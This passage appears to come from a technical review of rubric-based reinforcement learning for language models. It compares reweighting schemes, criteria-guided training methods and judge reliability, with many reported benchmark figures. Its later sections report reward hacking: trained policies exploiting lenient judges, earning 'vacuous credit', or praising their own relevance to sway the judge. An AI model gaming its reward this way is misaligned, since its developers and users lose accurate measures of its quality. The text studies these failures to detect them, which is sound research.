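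| | Factor, saturated criterion | Factor, half-met criterion | Half-met criterion's share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 37.5% |
| After one update | 0.934 | 1.10 | 41.4% |
| After three updates | 0.839 | 1.24 | 47.1% |
| Limit | 0.67 | 1.5 | 57.3% |

If the rubric had only this class, these changes would not affect the advantages, because only one criterion separates the rollouts. With a second class, the half-met criterion would gain influence relative to the mixed criteria in that class.

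On Prompt A, each of the three criteria is the only one in its class, so dividing by the class total cancels its factor. POW3R therefore gives the same advantages as the class-balanced reward (−0.90, 0.30, 1.51 and −0.90). As with the other methods that treat classes equally, rollout 2 ranks above the correct rollout 1. POW3R keeps the human weights only as a starting point within each class, although Tyagi and colleagues describe it as preserving them.

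### Results against three other rewards

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 image questions, with an average of 8.4 criteria each, and three on HealthBench's English conversations. They compared POW3R with an ordinary weighted sum, the class-balanced reward without factors, and an all-or-nothing reward that requires every necessary criterion, or a perfect HealthBench score. Each result is an average of three runs with 16 rollouts per prompt. The test scores use the original weights, and the HealthBench test set is its 500 hardest conversations:

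| Model and test set | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Weighted sum | Class-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma3-4B, images | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
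| Gemma3-4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

The models learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, probably because in most groups every rollout failed. POW3R had the highest score in every row, but about 45% of its total gain over the weighted sum came from balancing the classes. The factors added between 0.8 and 2.2 points.

Training one class at a time raised HealthBench scores by 1.1 to 2.6 points in experiments by Lan and colleagues. The class-balanced column shows that balancing the classes within a single reward raised scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points, though on a harder test set and with different judges. Much of the benefit of training one class at a time could therefore come from giving small classes more influence.

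POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, but 18 of the 30 were on outside image benchmarks, where it won 14, often by a few tenths of a point. Tyagi and colleagues also measured strict completion, the share of prompts on which the response meets every required criterion. On the image questions, POW3R had the highest strict completion for all three models. On Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, it reached 20.2%, compared with 18.7% for the class-balanced reward.

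POW3R had mixed results on strict completion in HealthBench. With Qwen3-4B, it reached 5.4%, compared with 4.6% for the class-balanced reward and 3.8% for the weighted sum. With the other two models, it was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points behind the best alternative. On 500 prompts, a difference of 0.2 points is one response per run.

Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps to reach the same validation score. This estimate comes from Qwen3-VL-4B on image questions and is coarse, because they validated only every 83 steps. POW3R had reached a score of 46.0 by step 83, compared with step 249 for the ordinary weighted sum (a factor of 3) and step 332 for the class-balanced reward (a factor of 4).

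### Does a wider spread explain the gain?

Tyagi and colleagues attribute the gain to a wider spread of rewards. In their diagnostic data, POW3R moved 8 to 12 percentage points of weight away from saturated and dead criteria, which raised the standard deviation of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%. The more weight it moved on a prompt, the more the spread grew.

Shifting weight from criteria on which all rollouts score the same to criteria on which they differ will usually widen the spread of rewards, so this result is largely arithmetic. Tyagi and colleagues also measured the spread before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the wider spread can't explain the gain by itself, just as the variance-contraction theorem couldn't explain the gain from alternation. A wider spread could help if it broke a tie across a whole group, but reweighting can't break the tie when every criterion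 is saturated or dead.

The factors must therefore work by changing the balance among mixed criteria. Within a class, a criterion that half the rollouts meet gains influence over one that nearly all or nearly none meet. Per-reward normalisation does the opposite, giving the most influence to rare passes and rare failures. DVAO also weights rewards by their spread, but this only cancels the normalisation.

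Between classes, the factors partly undo a side effect of class balancing. In the example, one class has a saturated criterion of weight 5 and a half-met criterion of weight 3. Suppose a second class has only one criterion, which is mixed and also has weight 3. Under the ordinary weighted sum, the two mixed criteria have equal influence. Class balancing gives the first class's mixed criterion only 37.5% as much influence as the second's, and POW3R raises this to 57.3% in the limit. Putting much of the weight on saturated and dead criteria is therefore harmless under the weighted sum, but it distorts the class-balanced reward.

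Noise in the judge's verdicts also looks like useful spread. The training judge agreed with a stronger reference judge on 91.4% of verdicts. If a judge wrongly failed 8.6% of responses on a criterion that every response meets, the verdicts would have a spread of 0.28, more than half the maximum of 0.5. POW3R could then give extra weight to a criterion on which the responses don't differ.

### How often did each prompt come up?

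Each factor belongs to one criterion of one prompt, so changing it has no effect until the trainer uses that prompt again. Tyagi and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their settings limit the possible range. Each training step used 32 sequences, four on each of eight GPUs, and training ran for up to 664 steps.

If a sequence means one rollout, each step covers two prompts and the whole run covers 1,328 of the 8,000 prompts. No prompt repeats, so every factor is still 1 when it is used. If a sequence means a prompt with all its rollouts, one pass takes 250 steps and the run makes about 2.7 passes. Either way, POW3R should be identical to the class-balanced reward for the first 250 steps, but it was already clearly ahead at step 83.

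Chance could explain that early lead, but the reported factors also suggest that they were updated more than once per pass. The factors' standard deviation within a class, averaged over the whole run, was 0.060 to 0.089. With 2.7 passes and one update per pass, the formulas allow an average of at most about 0.068, and five of the six classes exceed this. The code may update the factors earlier than the paper describes, perhaps by using the current rollouts. Until that is clear, the experiment is good evidence that the trained models scored higher but weak evidence for the published update rule.

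*RuACT* reports smaller gains from a simplified reweighting baseline inspired by POW3R, using two models trained on medical and science prompts for 200 steps. With Qwen3-4B, reweighting averaged 57.28 across four benchmarks, compared with 56.52 for GRPO on the ordinary weighted sum. With Qwen3-1.7B, the averages were 45.27 and 45.04, and reweighting lowered the score on both medical benchmarks. These runs are not an exact replication of POW3R, and *RuACT* uses the baseline to show the advantages of its own method.

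### Focal Reward favours what is still unmet

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, give more weight to criteria with more room for improvement. Their judge compares two rollouts at a time and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The method then works as follows:

1. Using the original weights, the trainer adds up the criterion scores and compares every pair of rollouts. A rollout gains 2 points for a clear win and 1 for a narrow one, and loses as many for a defeat. Its total is $R_i$.
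2. The trainer gives each rollout an importance proportional to $\exp(R_i/10)$. With eight rollouts, one that wins every comparison clearly has about 16 times the importance of one that loses them all clearly.
3. For each criterion, it averages the scores with these importances and divides by 10. The result, $P_k$, is the criterion's saturation, which ranges from 0 to 1.
4. It multiplies each original weight by $(1-P_k+\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights to keep their total unchanged.
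5. It compares all pairs again with the new weights, and the new points become the rewards.

Focal Reward uses only the current group of responses, so it adapts even if each prompt comes up only once. It works with any rubric and needs no classes.

Huang and colleagues trained three models for three epochs, on 10,000 general prompts and separately on 10,000 science prompts. They compared Focal Reward with fixed weights, either uniform or predicted by GPT-4o. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

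| Model | Untrained | Fixed, uniform | Fixed, predicted | Focal, from uniform | Focal, from predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 43.49 | 43.25 | 45.68 | 45.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.98 | 58.01 | 58.64 | 60.02 | 59.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.42 | 65.47 | 66.36 | 67.91 | 68.86 |

Two stricter rules, a veto and a reward based on the lowest criterion score, did worse on average than fixed weights for every model. Huang and colleagues report that Focal Reward beat the strongest fixed rule in all 18 pairings of a model and a benchmark, counting the better of its two versions each time. On Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B, for instance, the version that started from uniform weights scored 59.83, below the 60.23 for predicted weights. Arena-Hard also accounted for more than half of the largest model's 2.50-point average gain, as that model's score there rose from 80.21 to 88.69.

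The gains were largest on hard criteria, which Focal Reward is meant to help. Huang and colleagues called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 on it, and easy if it averaged above 8.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria was 47.4% with Focal Reward and 39.2% with fixed weights. On easy criteria, it was 88.2% with Focal Reward and 88.6% with fixed weights. Focal Reward also led to shorter responses, averaging 1,083 tokens compared with 1,351 for fixed weights, though the untrained model averaged only 463.

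In an ablation on the same model, Focal Reward averaged 48.62 on the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.15 for uniform fixed weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated the focal weights once and then froze them, the average fell to 46.04, so the gain depended on updating the weights as the policy changed. Giving all rollouts equal importance when estimating saturation lowered the average to 46.70.

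### Where the two methods disagree

POW3R gives the most weight to criteria that half the rollouts meet, while Focal Reward gives the most to criteria that none meet. The following table applies both rules to a class of five equally weighted criteria in a group of 16. It uses POW3R's limiting factors and, for Focal Reward, takes the pass rate as the saturation, ignoring the extra importance of strong rollouts:

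| Rollouts that meet the criterion | Share of weight, POW3R | Share of weight, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 47% |
| 1 | 22% | 41% |
| 8 | 30% | 12% |
| 15 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 13% | 0% |

Only the criteria in the middle three rows can affect the ranking of rollouts. Compared with a criterion that half the rollouts meet, one that only a single rollout meets gets about three quarters of the weight under POW3R and three and a half times the weight under Focal Reward.

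Focal Reward is the better choice if the rare pass is a real success that the policy should repeat. If the pass is the judge's mistake, Focal Reward amplifies the mistake, while POW3R limits its effect. But POW3R may be slow to teach a hard criterion, because the criterion gets less weight until the policy meets it more often. No experiment compares the two methods on the same prompts.

Focal Reward's large weight on dead criteria doesn't help the model learn them, but it can change the rewards. Suppose a dead criterion and one with a saturation of 0.7 each start with half the weight. The second criterion's share falls to about 8%, so a 4-point lead on it counts as 0.33 points instead of 2. The threshold for a clear win is 1 point, so the clear win becomes a narrow one.

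### Easy criteria first

A curriculum is another way to change weights during training. *RuCL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses general criteria for visual reasoning that recur across prompts, such as whether the response identifies the right objects and whether its reasoning is coherent. The judge also decides whether each criterion applies to a given prompt. *RuCL* discards criteria that rarely apply, then sorts the rest into easy and hard by how often the untrained model passes them.

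Training starts with the easy criteria, and the weight on the hard ones gradually rises once the average score on the easy ones has stayed above a threshold for several steps. Chen and colleagues justify this order with the coefficient of variation, which is highest for rarely met criteria, and conclude that such criteria mostly provide noise. SAW uses the same coefficient to give them more weight, so the coefficient alone doesn't show which order is better. In a group-relative method, pass rates of 5% and 95% also produce the same variance, so a criterion that is almost always met is no more informative than one that is almost never met.

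With the curriculum and a reward for correct final answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 60.06% on seven benchmarks, 7.83 percentage points more than before training. This gain comes from all the training, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the curriculum's order. The schedule also relies on batch averages for criteria that prompts share, and most criteria written for a single prompt don't have such averages.

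### A different path or a different goal?

When criteria conflict, changing their weights during training can change which response training prefers. If a policy can meet every criterion at once, doing so remains the target under any positive weights. Tyagi and colleagues say that reweighting changes only the training reward and leaves the evaluation target alone, which is true of their tests because those use the original weights.

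If every response to a prompt meets exactly one of two criteria, with weights of 5 and 3, the weighted sum is highest when the policy always meets the heavier one, for an average of 5 points. Suppose Focal Reward is used instead, each criterion's saturation again equals its pass rate, and the heavier criterion's pass rate is $p$. The new weights are then proportional to $5(1-p)^2$ and $3p^2$, which are equal when $p$ is about 56%. Training favours the heavier criterion below that rate and the lighter one above it, so the policy would settle near 56% and average only 4.1 points. Focal Reward therefore favours balance between criteria even when this lowers the weighted score, which may be what a developer wants for uniform weights but not for carefully chosen ones.

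POW3R would keep the author's preference here if both criteria belonged to the same class, because pass rates of $p$ and $1-p$ have the same spread. In other cases it can reverse the order. Suppose a class has a criterion of weight 5 that 1 of 16 rollouts meets and another of weight 4 that 8 of the 16 meet. Their factors approach 0.84 and 1.20, so the weights become 4.2 and 4.8. A response that meets only the less important criterion then earns more than one that meets only the more important one. The original order returns as the first criterion's pass rate rises, but the reversal slows that rise.

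When scored with the original weights, POW3R did better than the weighted sum for all six models, so on average the benefits of reweighting outweighed the harm from these distortions. A developer who wants reweighting to change how the model learns, but not the final objective, could restore the original weights towards the end of training, but neither team reports trying this.

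## Can the text of the criteria be used for more than a score?

In the methods so far, the judge usually reads the criteria and the policy only gets a number. But the policy is a language model, so it can read the criteria too. A trainer can therefore tell the policy in words what its responses lack, for any rubric and without giving each criterion an entry in a fixed vector. MetaAligner needs descriptions of the objectives every time it edits a response, whereas the methods below use the text only during training.

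### Unexplored and suppressed criteria

*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults of GRPO with a weighted-sum reward. One is that the policy learns nothing from dead criteria ("unexplored" in the paper's terms).

The second fault affects criteria that some rollouts do meet. On Prompt A, rollout 1 states the drug interaction correctly, but its advantage is −0.17. GRPO applies this advantage to every token, so the update makes both the correct advice and the technical language less likely.

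A criterion counts as suppressed only if the rollouts that meet it have negative advantages in total, or if their advantages sum to zero and at most half the group meets it. By this definition, correctness is not suppressed on Prompt A, because Rollout 3 also meets it and the two rollouts' advantages add up to 1.39. The sum could never be negative here, because correctness has half the total weight, so every correct rollout scores at least 0.5 and every incorrect one scores at most 0.5.

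Criteria with lower weights are more easily suppressed. If rollout 3 had used technical language, its reward would be 0.8, and the four advantages would be 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. Only rollouts 2 and 4 would use plain language, and their advantages would sum to −1.41, so that criterion would be suppressed.

The GRPO formula shows when this happens. If $S_k$ is the set of rollouts that meet criterion $k$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then

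$$\sum_{i\in S_k}A_i=\frac{G}{\sigma\sum_l w_l}\Big(w_k\operatorname{Var}(c_k)+\sum_{l\ne k}w_l\operatorname{Cov}(c_k,c_l)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is positive for every mixed criterion, and the second is negative when rollouts that meet criterion $k$ tend to fail the others. If the criteria really conflict, suppression may be the right result given the author's weights. But it can also happen by chance. In a rubric with eight independent, equally weighted criteria, each with a pass rate of 50%, a criterion that four of eight rollouts meet is suppressed by chance about 17% of the time. These chance effects largely cancel out over many groups, so the policy can still learn a criterion that is sometimes suppressed.

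Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues and found suppressed criteria in over 25% of samples throughout training, with an average of more than 1.2 in each affected sample. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, reported suppressed criteria in over 57% of samples for the same model and dataset, with an average of 1.8. The later version's definition counts slightly more cases, so the change in definition can't explain the drop. In the later version, only 6% to 8% of samples on science prompts had suppressed criteria. Unexplored criteria were far more common, occurring in 70% to 92% of samples, depending on the model, subject and stage of training.

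### Showing the criteria while the policy writes

The most direct remedy for unexplored criteria is to put them in the prompt. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, do this in their method, RuscaRL, and remove the criteria as training goes on. Rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ sees this share of the rubric:

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{125(t-0.2)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

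Here $t$ is the fraction of training completed. With eight rollouts and eleven criteria, the rollouts initially receive 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 criteria. The first factor falls from 99.8% to 0.2% between $t = 0.15$ and $t = 0.25$, so the policy receives no criteria for roughly the last three quarters of training.

Showing the policy the criteria during training creates a mismatch with use, because real users don't supply a rubric. Suppose the policy reads the criterion "asks which medicine" and begins its answer to Prompt A with that question. The rest of the response then builds on an opening that the policy might not have written without the criterion. In use, the policy may open differently and have to continue from text it rarely saw in training.

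RuscaRL handles the mismatch partly by removing the criteria on a schedule and partly through how it computes the update. The policy samples a response with the criteria visible, but the trainer computes the response's probability given only the user's question. The update therefore makes a well-rewarded response more likely when the criteria are absent. It still compares rollouts that saw different numbers of criteria, so a rollout that saw none can get a negative advantage just because the others saw more.

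Zhou and colleagues compared RuscaRL with ordinary rubric training and with a version that kept the whole rubric in the prompt throughout. These are the scores on 500 HealthBench conversations:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| GRPO, criteria never visible | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Criteria always visible | 36.8 | 21.7 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 46.3 |

The policy did much worse when the criteria stayed visible than when they were never shown, which suggests that it came to depend on them. The benefit of RuscaRL shrank when the model was first trained on example responses by GPT-4.1. The instruction-tuned model then scored 55.5 with rubric training and 56.9 with RuscaRL, while the base model scored slightly lower with RuscaRL (35.4) than with rubric training (36.5). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the examples and the visible criteria both help the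 policy find good responses, so their benefits overlap.

### Rewriting the best response

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, limit the help to one rollout per group. Their method, RGR-GRPO, works like this:

1. The policy writes seven responses without seeing the rubric, and the judge scores them.
2. If the best response meets every criterion, the policy writes an eighth in the same way.
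3. Otherwise, the policy sees its best response and a list of the criteria it failed, and writes an improved version as the eighth.
4. The trainer computes advantages over all eight.

The rewritten response is off-policy, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the one the policy samples from in normal use. Like RuscaRL, the method computes its probability without the hints. For each token in the rewritten response, it replaces the usual probability ratio with

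$$f(\pi)=\frac{\pi}{\pi+0.1}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's current probability for that token. Bi and colleagues say that this gives more importance to unlikely tokens. Differentiating $f$ shows that the push on a token's log-probability is proportional to $0.1\pi/(\pi+0.1)^2$. This is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 10%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 0.1%. The policy therefore learns most from wording it already considers possible and very little from wording it would almost never produce.

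Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from several subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics, 8.4% in chemistry and 6.6% in general reasoning over GRPO rewarded only for correct final answers. These figures combine the benefits of the rubric reward and the rewriting. They report that the full method also beat the rubric reward alone, and that comparison is a better measure of what rewriting adds. They used the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate all the scores somewhat.

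Two earlier off-policy methods, one of which mixed in responses written by OpenAI's o3, gained less than the on-policy methods in the same experiments, and their training became unstable. Bi and colleagues attribute this to text that differed too much from what the policy would write. For the same reason, they skip the rewrite when the policy has already produced a perfect response.

### Learning from a teacher that has read the criteria

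In CriPO, the policy writes every response from the user's question alone, with no guided rollouts. The trainer uses the criteria only when it computes the update. The same model, with extra text in its prompt, then acts as its own teacher, a technique called on-policy self-distillation.

For unexplored criteria, the procedure is as follows:

1. The trainer takes the rollout with the highest advantage, $y^*$.
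2. It gives the teacher the question, this rollout and up to three unexplored criteria, with an instruction to revise the response as little as possible.
3. The teacher doesn't write a revision. The trainer runs it over the tokens of $y^*$ and records which token it would choose next at each position.
4. It compares these predictions with those of the policy, which hasn't seen the criteria.
5. It keeps the positions that account for 95% of the total difference, and trains the policy to predict what the teacher predicts there.

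The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*,C_u,y^*_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big)$$

$T$ is the set of selected positions, $C_u$ contains the unexplored criteria and $y^*_{<t}$ is the response before position $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's predictions are from the teacher's. With the direction used here, it is large when the teacher assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the policy, so the loss pushes the policy towards new wording. The trainer holds the teacher's predictions fixed and adds a small multiple of this loss to the GRPO loss.

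Suppose Prompt A's rubric also required the response to recommend speaking to a pharmacist, and no rollout did. At the end of a paragraph in rollout 3, the teacher might predict a sentence beginning "Ask", and the loss would make the policy more likely to produce that word there. But rollout 3 continues with something else, so the teacher doesn't predict the rest of the sentence. The policy has to complete it in a later rollout, where GRPO can reward it.

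Xia and colleagues checked that the teacher knows how to meet the missing criteria by letting it write full responses. The best of four responses met 43% to 64% of the criteria that the policy had missed. This shows that the model can often meet these criteria, although doing so is easier when it writes a full revision than when it makes single-token predictions along an existing response.

### Protecting part of a penalised response

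A different teacher handles suppressed criteria. For each rollout with a negative advantage, the trainer finds the suppressed criteria that the rollout meets and prompts the teacher to change or delete the parts that meet them. If the teacher assigns a probability below 10% to a token that the policy wrote, the trainer treats that token as helping to meet one of those criteria. The trainer selects at most ten of these tokens per response and skips responses longer than 2,048 tokens.

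The trainer then changes the advantage of the selected tokens. If every one of these criteria also has a rollout with a positive advantage, the selected tokens get an advantage of 0, which removes the penalty. Otherwise they get 0.1, which makes them slightly more likely. The rest of the response keeps its negative advantage. (The earlier version of the method always used 0.1.)

In the original Prompt A example, this changes nothing, because no criterion is suppressed. Rollout 1 keeps its penalty, including on the correct drug advice. In the variant where rollout 3 uses technical language, the trainer would look for the plain wording in rollout 4 and give it an advantage of 0.1, while still penalising the rest of the response for its wrong advice. But plain language is a property of the whole text, so ten tokens could hardly represent it. Xia and colleagues note a similar problem with criteria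 that require avoiding something, because there may be no token that expresses an omission.

In a sample of 8,497 tokens that the teacher picked, about 44% were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and only 22% were content words such as "liver" or "therapy". Xia and colleagues argue that the formatting tokens help preserve the structure of useful passages.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* reports a test that suggests caution. On reasoning tasks without rubrics, researchers rescored the same response twice, once after telling the model the response was correct and once after telling it the response was incorrect. Most of the affected tokens' scores shifted in the same direction both times, and the largest shifts were on words that are easy to replace. A token's score may therefore change in response to almost any change in the prompt. Giving CriPO's teacher an unrelated criterion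 would show how many of its selections result from this effect. The same question applies to *CoRT* (2026), which rescores a response with the criteria removed from the context and uses the differences to assign credit to each token.

### How much each correction helps

Xia and colleagues trained two models for 400 steps, separately on medical and science prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. HeRL, another method in the comparison, has the policy read the criteria that its failed responses missed and then revise those responses.

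| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Self-distillation alone, with the whole rubric | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 61.2 | 69.1 |
| RuscaRL | 62.6 | 71.2 |
| HeRL | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| CriPO | 64.1 | 72.4 |

Self-distillation without a reward made both models worse, so in these experiments the text of the criteria supplements the score but doesn't replace it. CriPO took about 7% longer to train than GRPO, while RuscaRL took 58% longer and HeRL 71%. When the team repeated the comparison on Qwen3-4B with three seeds, CriPO outperformed GRPO with all three.

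A second evaluation, with the training judge, separates the two corrections:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with the loss for unexplored criteria | 47.7 | 62.1 |
| CriPO (both corrections) | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| RuscaRL | 46.8 | 62.5 |

Most of CriPO's gain comes from the loss for unexplored criteria. With that loss alone, Qwen3-4B scored slightly below RuscaRL, which uses guided rollouts. It is therefore unclear whether CriPO is better because it avoids the mismatch between training and use, though avoiding it does save time.

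The evidence that CriPO finds the right tokens is mixed. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, replacing the selected tokens with the same number of random ones. On test questions from the same dataset, the score fell from 63.1 to 61.6, almost the same as with no correction for suppressed criteria (61.4). On HealthBench, the score was 65.6 with the selected tokens, 65.1 with random tokens and 64.2 with no correction, so random tokens gave most of the benefit. The correction reduced suppression only slightly, from 25.1% to 22.7% of medical test prompts.

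The choice of training algorithm affected scores more than adding CriPO did. DAPO without either correction scored 66.8 on the medical test questions and 68.9 on HealthBench, higher than CriPO with GRPO. Adding CriPO to DAPO raised these scores by 1.6 and 0.3 points.

Answer length also complicates the results. In the medical runs, the correction for suppressed criteria increased the average response from about 830 to 1,290 tokens. Doubling the weight of the loss for unexplored criteria raised the HealthBench score from 65.6 to 68.9, but responses grew to 3,180 tokens. Xia and colleagues kept the lower weight and consider the extra content relevant. But their benchmarks mostly reward covering more criteria, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical answers became longer and covered more but were much less appropriate.

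### Adding criteria during training

All of these methods help the policy meet an existing rubric. But rubrics can leave things out, and some problems appear only once training has begun. For instance, a policy may learn to call its own advice highly relevant, which can lead the judge to rate it as relevant. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) therefore uses a language model to add criteria based on what the policy is currently writing.

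Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds these steps to each update:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or a recent version of the policy.
2. A language model compares the responses in pairs and looks for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with positive weights, then merges duplicates. About eight new criteria remain.
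4. The judge scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO uses the weighted sum.

In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses both mention this and earn full marks, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the responses can suggest a new criterion that distinguishes them.

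Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error that missing criteria cause. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of all relevant criteria, some in the rubric and some missing. Let $g_U$ be the gradient of the true reward, $g_R$ the gradient of the rubric's reward and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the missing part of the reward can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of those weights, written $\|w_I\|_1$. This gives

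$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers the bound, which is the argument for finding every relevant criterion. But lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. For example, a missing criterion that every response meets contributes to the bound but not to the expected gradient. The proof also doesn't cover the new error introduced when the language model generates a criterion that isn't part of the true reward and gives it weight. Rezaei and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce the missing weight and don't claim that it recovers every true criterion.

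OnlineRubrics was tested by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts, with about 10 human-written criteria each, and separately on 1,864 expert science and mathematics prompts, with 18 each. It improved on training with the human rubrics alone by up to 8% across several benchmarks. It also scored higher on held-out prompts with fixed human-written rubrics, which is useful evidence because the method hadn't written any of those criteria. Using a recent version of the policy as the control worked about as well as using the original model, if not better.

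With OnlineRubrics, the objectives for a prompt also change over time. The published algorithm starts with an empty list of new criteria at every step, so a criterion may exist for only one update. POW3R, which adjusts each criterion's weight between visits to a prompt, would have no history for such a criterion. GRPO can still use the criterion, because all rollouts in the current group are scored with the same extended rubric. But the average training reward becomes harder to interpret, as it could fall only because the new criteria are harder to meet.

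## How can one tell a better model from a better score?

A rising training reward is weak evidence that a model has improved, because all the methods in the previous sections change the training signal. Alternation scores a different class in each epoch, POW3R shifts the weights and OnlineRubrics adds criteria, so their training curves measure different things. Researchers therefore compare trained models on held-out prompts, usually with a judge that checks each response against a rubric.

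Such a test is only as reliable as its judge. With a fixed objective such as harmlessness, a developer can collect thousands of human labels and measure how often the judge is wrong, but this isn't possible for a criterion written for one prompt. If the same judge also supplied the training reward, a model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes will also score well on the test.

### A different judge, a different winner

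Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with judges of four sizes, all from the Qwen3 family. They then scored each trained model twice, once with the judge from its training and once with the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters:

| Judge in training | Weighted sum, scored by training judge | Weighted sum, scored by 32B judge | Alternating, scored by training judge | Alternating, scored by 32B judge |
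|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 8B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 14B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 32B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the 4B judge is used in training, the two scores for the weighted sum differ by 0.22. The smaller judges may be more lenient, or the models may have learned to exploit them, and the final scores don't show which. The last row has no gap only because the same judge was used for training and final scoring. A stronger judge's scores might differ from the 32B judge's in the same way.

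Which method scores higher also depends on the judge. In the first three rows, the weighted sum leads under the training judge and alternation leads under the 32B judge, in each case by 0.01 to 0.03. Many of the gains reported for rubric methods are just as small, at one to three points out of 100. If only the training judge has measured such a gain, the model may just suit that judge better.

The first three rows are better evidence for alternation than the main results, where Qwen3-32B was both the training judge and the test judge. In these three rows, the 32B judge was not used in training and still rated alternation higher each time. But it may make some of the same mistakes as the smaller judges from its family, and a lead of 0.01 could be mostly rounding.

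### How much of the new credit is real?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the training judge with a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint. They calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

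When GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training Qwen2.5-7B, the share of new passes that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may come from how the share is defined. Once a model stops improving, few new passes reflect real progress, so errors make up a larger share even if the judge makes no more of them than before.

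HealthBench scores provide a separate check on the medical runs. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

On responses from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science. GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92.1% of the time in both subjects. The main comparison between CriPO and GRPO uses GPT-4o-mini as the test judge and shows gaps of about three points. Random errors would tend to shrink such gaps, but a systematic bias, such as one toward longer answers, could create them.

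Another proposed check needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the trainer measures how much less likely the same responses are without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests the policy has learned to write as the rubric specifies. Within each of the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. It can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

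### Credit for content that isn't there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) study what they call vacuous credit, where the judge passes a criterion even though the response lacks the information or action it requires. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. A criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

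To find out whether credit depends on the required content, they ran a deletion test:

1. They took 1,000 training responses that the judge had passed on a certain criterion.
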